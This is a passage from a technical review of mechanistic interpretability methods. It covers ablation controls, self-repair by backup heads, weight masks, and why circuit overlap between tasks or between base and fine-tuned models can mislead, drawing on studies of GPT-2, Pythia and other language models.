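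Setting outputs to zero is also a harsh test. In the distilled 1.5B model, removing heads taken from a circuit for trivia questions brought every score to zero, which suggests that removing a few heads can break a small model regardless of their role. In a pilot on AMC, Park and colleagues also tried replacing outputs with their average. Removing five new heads this way lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, as did removing five base heads. They chose zero ablation partly because averaging did not distinguish the two groups.

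Scaling heads up or down gave equally unspecific results. In the base model, halving the GRPO heads' outputs lowered the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 and raised the MATH score, and so did multiplying the outputs by 1.3. If the heads had a specific function in solving AIME problems, we might expect the two changes to have opposite effects.

The prompts are another source of doubt. For a reasoning model, the clean prompt included a typical opening of its own answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt used the base model's usual opening, such as "To determine the". For the base model, the openings were swapped. The resulting circuits may therefore partly reflect how each model continues in its own style rather than how it solves the problem. Some of the differences between circuits may also come from this swap. The doubled overlap on the Mary-and-John sentences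 shows how much the choice of corrupted prompt can matter.

### How a head can enter a circuit without being new

Even a well-designed comparison of circuits turns a continuous score into a yes or no about whether a component is in the circuit. If the cut-off is 0.10, a head that rises from 0.09 to 0.11 counts as new, while one that rises from 0.11 to 0.50 does not. When the circuit keeps a fixed number of top-scoring edges, a head can enter even if the score of its edge hasn't changed. Suppose three edges from different heads score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the circuit keeps the top two. If the second edge falls to 0.1 after fine-tuning, the third edge and its head join the circuit, although that edge still scores 0.2.

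Park and colleagues also compared scores directly, dividing the change in each head's total score by the sum of its scores before and after fine-tuning. The heads with the largest changes broadly matched those they had called emergent. However, they added up the scores of only the edges that passed the cut-off, so a head whose edges all fell just below it in the base model would still look absent.

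A real rise in score can also come from changes outside the head. An edge's score is the difference in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver. The first factor grows if earlier components give the head more informative input, and the second grows if later components respond more strongly to its output. Either can happen without any change to the head's own weights, so EAP-IG can list a head as new when only the routing around it has changed.

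Park and colleagues compared circuits in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched on and off. Many heads appeared only in the circuit for the mode without reasoning, but they cannot be new components because the two modes use the same weights and differ only in the prompt. Prakash and colleagues found a larger circuit of 175 heads in Goat. When they kept only those heads in the original Llama and replaced the rest with averages, Llama's accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. Most of the 175 heads had not been in Llama's own circuit, but together they could already do the task before any fine-tuning.

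## Removing components to see which behaviours depend on them

Most of the circuits in the previous section came from attribution scores, which are only estimates. Ablation tests a component directly, but a drop in one behaviour is weak evidence on its own. Removing a large enough part of a network harms almost everything it does, so researchers compare the damage across several behaviours and against the damage from removing other parts.

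### Single and double dissociation

This way of reasoning comes from the study of brain damage. Some patients with lesions can speak but not sing, while others, with damage elsewhere, can sing but not speak. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives this as an example of double dissociation and treats it as strong evidence that speaking and singing depend on different areas of the brain.

Suppose that removing part P of a model lowers its accuracy on task A from 90% to 40% but has no effect on task B, and that removing part Q does the reverse. The two tasks then depend on at least some different parts. If removing either part harms both tasks, the tasks share parts.

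Finding only half of this pattern is much weaker evidence. Suppose tasks A and B depend on exactly the same neurons, but A is harder and fails once 20% of them are removed, while B fails only once half are removed. Removing 30% would then harm A but not B. No removal would harm B but not A, so finding both halves of the pattern rules out this explanation. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports a single dissociation. Removing the hidden units of a small network one at a time affected its repetition of real and invented words to a similar degree, with somewhat more errors on the invented ones. Removing a unit never produced the opposite pattern.

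Even a double dissociation does not prove that a network has separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites work from 1993 in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged small networks to varying degrees and produced double dissociations, although the networks had no separate modules.

The same logic can be used to compare two models, with models in place of tasks. If ablating a head harms a behaviour in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model, that is a single dissociation, and the fine-tuned model may simply be more fragile. The case for separate mechanisms is stronger if ablating another head harms the behaviour only in the base model.

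### Random controls of equal size

Fragility is also why researchers compare their results with the effect of removing random components. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, chose eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made mostly of repeated symbols. Removing those heads while the model answered questions about which of two states had more supporting reports lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by only 0.8 points, so the number of heads removed does not alone explain the larger drop.

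A good control matches both the number and the type of components removed, since an MLP block is far larger than an attention head. In a small model, even a matched control may be uninformative. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 attention heads and MLP blocks in total. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that, for a multiple-choice question about colours, removing random components in this model did as much harm as removing a circuit of the same size.

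### How compensation can hide a dependence

Ablating an important component can also have little effect, because other components compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let everything downstream respond.

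For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation can also do damage by disrupting later layers. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 2 to the answer's logit would lower it by only 0.6.

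In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same kind of compensation after ablating single heads in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Researchers therefore cannot correct for it by multiplying every ablation effect by a constant.

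On the Mary-and-John sentences, for example, three heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output, and the model favours that name by a margin of 2.57. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing all three heads changed the margin by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the three together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

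To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them gone:

score of head u = (effect of removing u after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing u in the intact model)

This score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. EAP-IG did so 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is because a method that measures only the intact model cannot distinguish a backup that does nothing in that model from an irrelevant head.

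Whether backups really do nothing until they are needed is a matter of dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are already working against the component whose loss they seem to repair. They gave four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues turned it down gradually with a dial λ, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They then measured the contribution E of downstream units to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

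E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, so it opposes the verdict. With the signal at neutral, it contributes +1. The unit follows the same rule throughout, but someone who compared only these two states would conclude that a backup had switched on. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal settings also predicted the contributions at settings in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the Mary-and-John sentences behaved this way.

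The two accounts may describe different parts of the same response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the effects of removing, one by one, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, while other heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

On either account, the compensating components keep their weights and respond to a changed input, so ablation changes the routing in a model as well as removing a part. This can mislead comparisons between two models. Suppose a head does the same work in a base model and its fine-tuned version, but only the base model has a backup for it. Ablating the head then harms only the fine-tuned model, which makes it look as if fine-tuning recruited the head, when the models actually differ in the backup. Measuring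 the head's direct effect in both models, or removing the likely backups as well, would help expose the mistake.

### Masks over individual weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, removed individual weights instead of whole components. They argued that a neuron can simply pass on results that different weights have computed, so two tasks may share neurons without sharing any computation.

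Their method begins with a trained network whose weights stay fixed. Each weight gets a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero, and training adjusts the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for every weight kept. The surviving weights are those the subtask needs. Inverting the switches removes these weights and keeps the rest, which tests for dissociation. If the inverted network fails at the first subtask but still performs the second, the two subtasks use separate weights.

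Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse their own solutions by training them to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The operation is identical, so one adder could serve for both. In a plain feedforward network, the weights for the first sum, used alone, scored 100% on that sum and 1%, the level of guessing, on the second. With those weights removed, the network scored 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the scores after the same removal were 2% and 100%.

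Removing the weights for the second sum impaired that sum and spared the first, so this is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function. It shows that the network stores the two adders in different places, but not that they work differently. Similarly, if two models depend on different heads for a behaviour, those heads may still perform the same function.

A companion experiment used addition and multiplication, with the same inputs and outputs for both. The networks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Overall, sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

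Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is hard to learn, so networks rarely reuse a module. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring each pair of numbers to it in the same format and send the answers to different places. An ordinary network can move data only by multiplying it by weights, which usually changes the data too. Learning a second adder may be easier than learning the right connections to the first.

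The explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not test it directly. It also applies less clearly to transformers, because attention heads can vary what they read separately from how they transform it. The same paper's evidence on transformers comes from a different task, turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Masks fitted to some commands removed weights that the transformer needed for new combinations, even though the same rules governed both, so that transformer had apparently not learned fully reusable rules either.

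### Making heads act as they do in another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found much more reuse in GPT-2 Medium, using attention heads as the unit. One task used the Mary-and-John sentences. In the other, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the pencil's colour. Both tasks involve choosing one of several words in the prompt and copying it.

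Merullo and colleagues used path patching to select the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two resulting circuits shared 25 heads. The name task also used three inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, and one negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The colour task used three other heads, which gather information about the object in question. The circuits therefore overlap in 25 of 32 distinct heads, or 78%.

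The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. It always named one of the three colours in the question, so it struggled with choosing between them. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. The negative mover head mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which usually means that a head is idle. All four heads were therefore present, but they attended to unhelpful positions.

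Merullo and colleagues tested this diagnosis by forcing the four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, without changing any weights. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no previously correct answer became wrong. Redirecting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and redirecting only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

This tests routing directly, because the intervention changes only where the heads read from and leaves the rest to the model. Much of the improvement was predictable, since the inhibition heads lower the score of whatever they attend to, and the experimenters, who knew the right answer, pointed them at the wrong ones. Their effect on later heads is more informative. In the name task, the inhibition heads influence the mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. After the intervention in the colour task, the mover heads paid 8.7% less attention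 to the wrong colours on average, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. So once the inhibition heads had suitable attention patterns, they influenced the mover heads in the colour task as they do in the name task.

The experiment compares two tasks in one model, but the same approach would work for comparing two models. A base model might fail at a task that its fine-tuned version can do. If forcing a few of the base model's heads to attend to the right places lets it do the task, then it already had the components it needed.

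### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Removing a component can also restore a behaviour. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* to investigate whether fine-tuning erases an ability or only hides it. They studied small transformers on artificial tasks so that they knew exactly which abilities each model had before fine-tuning.

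In the main task, a model first learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string, practising mostly on the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper. A model that used this wrapper should fail on strings without the pattern, and models with little earlier practice on b did fail.

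If the old ability was still there, removing the wrapper should reveal it. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the model's counting of a. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability, while performance on the new task fell. This shows that the mechanism for counting a had survived, since removing so few neurons is very unlikely to have created it. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning changed only those neurons, because the researchers chose them for this effect.

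They checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the count of a from the residual stream after each layer. The probes worked about as well on most of the fine-tuned models as on the original. They did worse when the learning rate was higher and the model had been trained very little on b before fine-tuning. Whether an old ability survives therefore depends on how the fine-tuning was done, so the claim that fine-tuning only adds a wrapper does not always hold.

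In a further test, the researchers retrained the fine-tuned models to count a again. Models that had earlier practised more on b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and the others took about 3,000. A comparison model that started out on b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a.

Jain and colleagues repeated this test on small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The speed of recovery is hard to judge for several models, which still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories after the first step. Two others had fallen to 12%, the same rate as a model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining, these two reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the model pretrained without twists. So some of the ability had survived, though the advantage over learning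 from scratch was smaller than in the counting task.

A wrapper combines two of the explanations for why models differ. Both models share the original counting mechanism, but a few neurons in the fine-tuned model have a new function, which is to change how that mechanism's result reaches the output. Ablating those neurons separates their effect from that of the original mechanism, while comparing lists of important components might show only that the lists are mostly the same.

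### How specific circuits are to their tasks

Circuits for unrelated tasks can share most of their components, as they did in the Gemma-2 models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani also tested the effect of removing such circuits on six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the Mary-and-John sentences, copying a colour label in a multiple-choice question, and easy and hard school science questions. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B.

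For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples and found a circuit for each one, made up of the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. The models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks but more than 229,000 neurons. Li and Subramani scored the units with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a different way of tracing contributions backwards through the network.

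They calculated three measures. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average over examples of |task circuit ∩ example circuit| / |example circuit|

Necessity compares removing the task's circuit with removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

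If a model scores 90% intact, 70% without the random set and 25% without the circuit, the necessity is (70 − 25)/90, or 0.5. The specificity gap, a measure of dissociation, is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. If accuracy on addition falls by 60 points when its own circuit is removed and by an average of 58 points when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is 2 points.

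Li and Subramani measured accuracy on another 200 examples per task. The table gives median reuse and the averages of the other two measures over all models and tasks.

| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
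| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks pass the usual tests: the same components recur from one example to the next, and removing them does much more harm than removing random ones. But removing the circuit of a different task does almost the same harm, so these circuits show hardly any dissociation between tasks. With neuron circuits, removing a task's own neurons harms performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the neurons that recur across examples make up only a small part of each example's circuit.

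The choice of ablation does not explain the contrast. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave a gap for EAP-IG of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 points for neurons.

Some overlap between tasks is unavoidable in Gemma 2 2B because each example's circuit has 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks would share at least 22, an overlap of 0.85. In the Llama and Qwen models, attention heads make up most of each circuit and tasks overlap less, but the specificity gap is still close to zero, so the size of the MLP blocks can't fully explain it.

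Another possibility is that some components serve many tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in logical expressions, and 47% to the names in the Mary-and-John sentences. It evidently serves several tasks by attending to different tokens in each, so its routing varies with the prompt while its weights stay the same.

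The attribution method made a surprisingly large difference. For the same task in the same model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Someone who used EAP-IG on one model and RelP on another could therefore find a large difference between the models that came entirely from the methods.

Widely shared MLP blocks cannot have inflated the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, because their circuits contained only attention heads. They also point to a third task, comparing numbers, whose circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially no overlap with the one for the name task. Still, the repair experiment is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the percentage, since it tested what the heads do.

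### The same components at one scale, different ones at another

Li and Subramani compared tasks within a model, but the problem of unit size also arises when comparing two models. Suppose one MLP block appears in the circuits of both a base model and its fine-tuned version. The base model relies on neurons 1 to 50 in that block, and the fine-tuned model on neurons 26 to 75. The overlap is 1 if the unit is the whole block, but 0.33 if the unit is the neuron, because the models share 25 of the 75 neurons that either one relies on. Both figures are correct, so whether the models use "the same components" depends on whether a component is a block or a neuron.

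Smaller units aren't automatically better. If neuron circuits vary so much between examples, they will probably also differ between two samples of prompts in a single model. Low neuron overlap between two models therefore needs to be compared with the overlap between prompt samples within a single model, just as low edge overlap does.

The neurons that do recur may not be those that compute the answer. Removing the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences did not affect accuracy. To look more closely, Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. These features are directions in the residual stream that a separate network learns so that only a few are active at a time. Removing the 256 features that recurred across Mary-and-John examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own highest-scoring features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani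 concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name vary between examples. Features were otherwise about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

These results come from models of at most four billion parameters and from tasks with short answers. Larger models may have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific. In models of this size, high overlap between the circuits of a base model and its fine-tuned version is better evidence of a preserved mechanism if removing the shared components harms the behaviour in both models much more than it harms other behaviours.

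## When two different circuits perform the same computation

Low overlap between circuits can be as misleading as high overlap. Suppose three edges in a model each add 1 to the right answer's logit, and the model gives that answer if the logit rises by at least 2, so any two of the edges are enough. A search that tests edges one at a time will remove the first one it tests and keep the other two, because removing another would change the answer. It therefore returns edges 1 and 2, edges 1 and 3, or edges 2 and 3, depending on which edge it tests first. Any two of these circuits have an overlap of only 1/3, although they come from the same model, which adds the contributions of all three edges.

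The same could happen when the circuits come from a base model and its fine-tuned version.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the agreed tests.

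One study trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each circuit as a combination of simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, by matching each neuron's activations to a gate. On average, each circuit could be read in 535.8 different ways.

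As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Choosing only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

These networks are tiny, and language models might have less spare capacity for each task. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still very different from a transformer. They ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since several may be equally good for predicting or controlling a model. Uniqueness does matter for comparing two models, because anyone who claims that they use different circuits needs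 to rule out that both circuits are valid for both models.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in language models. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training data. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The task was the same in every condition, and the four larger models got at least 92.9% of answers right in each.

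Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits with ACDC, an automated search that works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on one edge at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. They ran the search three times for each model and condition, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

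The circuits looked specialised. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words. In Pythia-1.4B, only 15.4% of the edges occurred in all five conditions.

However, the difference between bands was small compared with the variation between repeated searches. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band would have seen an overlap of about 0.37 and might have concluded that the model handles rare and common words differently.

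### Running a circuit on another condition's prompts

A cross-condition transfer test checks whether the differences between two circuits matter. The experimenter extracts a circuit from one condition and runs it on prompts from another. If the two conditions need different computations, the circuit should do worse on the second.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also applied the test to the edges that made the circuits look specialised. They began with a core of edges that occurred in all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one condition. They measured how much these extra edges raised accuracy on that condition's own prompts and on the others:

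transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value near 1 means that the edges help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own condition. The table gives the results, with gains in percentage points.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on others | Transfer efficiency |
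|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

The extra edges raised accuracy more than the same number of random edges, which raised it by less than 3 points. But they were almost as useful for other conditions as for their own, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three searches.

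In Pythia-1.4B, the core, meaning the edges common to all five conditions, recovered only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges that occurred in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. We would expect this pattern if each search kept most of the same useful edges but happened to drop different ones, as in the example with three edges.

A circuit can also fail to transfer because it is too small. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rare words, while circuits for rare words scored 92.1% on common ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger. Transfer efficiency there was 94% to 99%, and in four of the five models the common-word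 circuits transferred better than the rare-word ones.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the extracted circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts were in the same band. This worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The test therefore shows that the answer has the same format in every band, but it is weaker evidence of how the model found it.

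Word frequency did affect how late the models settled on their predictions, which happened after 78% to 90% of their layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common words. The extracted circuits settled at nearly the same depths as the full models. The cause of the delay for rare words is unknown.

### Keeping an edge or keeping everything a component sends

A circuit's apparent faithfulness depends on what the experimenter leaves intact. Suppose a head sends its output to 20 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those 20 edges. In an edge-level evaluation, the component on that edge receives the head's clean output and the other 19 receive the corrupted version. In a source-level evaluation, all 20 receive the clean output because the head belongs to the circuit.

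In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all five conditions scored about 12% at the edge level but about 97% at the source level, so a source-level test alone would have made it look like nearly the whole mechanism. In Pythia-70M, the gap between the two scores was 22 points.

A source-level test can't identify the routing a behaviour depends on, because it keeps every outgoing connection of the chosen components and so can't show which ones are needed. Prakash and colleagues tested 72 heads this way, so their test did not show whether the heads were connected in the same way in each model.

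Edge-level evaluation also casts doubt on some circuits found with EAP-IG. EAP-IG scores each edge independently, so the highest-scoring edges may not form connected paths. In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG circuits needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the accuracy. Comparisons that keep only the top 50 or top 1,000 edges may therefore compare sets of edges that can't perform the task, although the number of edges needed will vary with the task and model.

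### A task with two real routes

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task that requires a model to use two different methods, depending on a cue in the first token of the prompt. With one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that followed it, while with the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

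They trained ten four-layer transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before extracting any circuits, they checked that the rules depended on different components. Six of the seven models showed a double dissociation, in which ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorised table, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

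In these six models, repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their size alone. On a test with two possible answers, a circuit for one rule scored 99.9% on its own rule and 57.7% on the other. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

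The control shows that the procedure can detect a large difference. Copying with attention heads and looking up a table in MLP blocks are about as different as two methods in a transformer can be, so it is unclear whether the procedure would detect a subtler difference, such as one between two sets of heads in a pretrained model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues state several other limits. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one way of varying the input. The smallest advantage their test could reliably detect was between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so the transfer test could miss cases where rare and common words use the same edge at different positions. The study also did not look for specialised features inside a component.

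### Two circuits in GPT-2 that share 4% of their edges

While Bayat Makou and colleagues let circuits differ by accident, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different ones on purpose. They used the Mary-and-John sentences and GPT-2 small. Their method gives every edge an adjustable mask and tunes the masks to minimise a sum of four terms:

task error + a × edges kept + b × completeness penalty + c × edges shared with earlier circuits

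The completeness penalty favours circuits whose removal breaks the task. The last term makes each new search less likely to select edges that earlier searches selected. Edges outside the circuit carry zeros. An answer counts as right if the circuit gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

The search produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each with 100% accuracy. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The model has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other test sets, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% and scored at least 91.3%.

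The penalty accounts for much of the difference. Without it, two searches from different random starting points gave circuits for the Mary-and-John sentences with an edge overlap of 18.5%. Each circuit used about 70% of the model's components, and their node overlap was 64.2%, a little above the 54% expected by chance. The two circuits therefore mainly connect the same components in different ways.

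Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model. They believe that, unlike backup heads, these mechanisms are active in normal operation, and that a circuit is one of many valid ways the model performs the task.

They support this with a counting argument. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, a circuit's effect is a sum, and there can be far more sets of edges than distinguishable sums. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 edges from 100. If we measure one number on each of three prompts, and each number has 1,000 distinguishable values, there are only a billion possible outcomes, so many circuits must have the same measured effect as another. With five prompts there are a thousand trillion outcomes, and the argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits have the same effect. The proof also assumes without showing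 that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's.

### One mechanism, several, or an artificial one

Bayat Makou and colleagues explain low overlap differently. They think searches sample from a large set of equivalent circuits, and they consider their evidence for several independent pathways inconclusive.

Some of Chen and colleagues' own results fit this view. Over 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits had an average of 929 edges, and only 11 edges occurred in all of them. Those 11 edges, about 1% of the average circuit, scored over 90% on their own, so the circuits shared a small core that was enough for most of the performance.

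Removing a whole circuit gave a similar result. With the first circuit removed, accuracy was 46.2%, slightly below guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. If the two circuits were fully independent, the second should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges were essential to both, or the rest of the model interfered with what remained of the second circuit. The search favoured circuits whose removal would have this effect, so the result does not rule out separate mechanisms.

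A third possibility is that the optimised masks create routes that the intact model does not use. Zeroing about 96% of the edges puts the remaining components in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the search then selects any combination that happens to favour the right name. Méloux and colleagues mention a related dispute over whether interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent a model's mechanism.

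The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found shows why this is a concern. It has only three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. It scores 86.7%, even though earlier research on GPT-2 small found that this head normally attends to the correct name and lowers that name's score.

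The three-edge circuit leaves out the head's query and key inputs, so the prompt can't affect where the head attends. The head probably averages over all positions and lowers the score of every name in the prompt. Since the wrong name occurs twice and the right name once, the wrong name's score would fall more, which would explain how the head can favour the right answer on its own. If so, the circuit solves the task by a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

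Chen and colleagues also tested whether any of the three edges is necessary. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more when they removed any one edge from the full model, but fell to about 31% when they removed two or three. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. They did find good circuits when they split the task in half by the order of the names, but these circuits are weak evidence for an alternative mechanism. Within each half, the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit can succeed without identifying which name is repeated.

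The scoring rule also affects how much circuits overlap. With another mask-based method, circuits scored only on choosing the right name overlapped by as little as 0.064, while those scored on reproducing the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens overlapped by at least 0.340. The stricter test therefore left fewer circuits to choose from, and some of the variety under the looser test may have come from shortcuts.

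Two experiments could help separate the three readings. Researchers could replace the information on a circuit's edges with information from another prompt and leave the rest of the model running. If the intact model uses that circuit, its answer should shift. They could also compare attention patterns and activations inside the isolated circuit with those in the full model. Large differences would suggest that the route is artificial.

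If the intact model uses both circuits, the next step is to remove the edges unique to each circuit, first separately and then together. If the two mechanisms are independent, removing either set should have little effect, and removing both should make the model fail the task. But one redundant mechanism can produce the same pattern. In the example with three edges, removing edge 2 or edge 3 alone does no harm, while removing both leaves the answer with a gain of only 1. Other components can also compensate for the removed edges, which makes the result harder to interpret.

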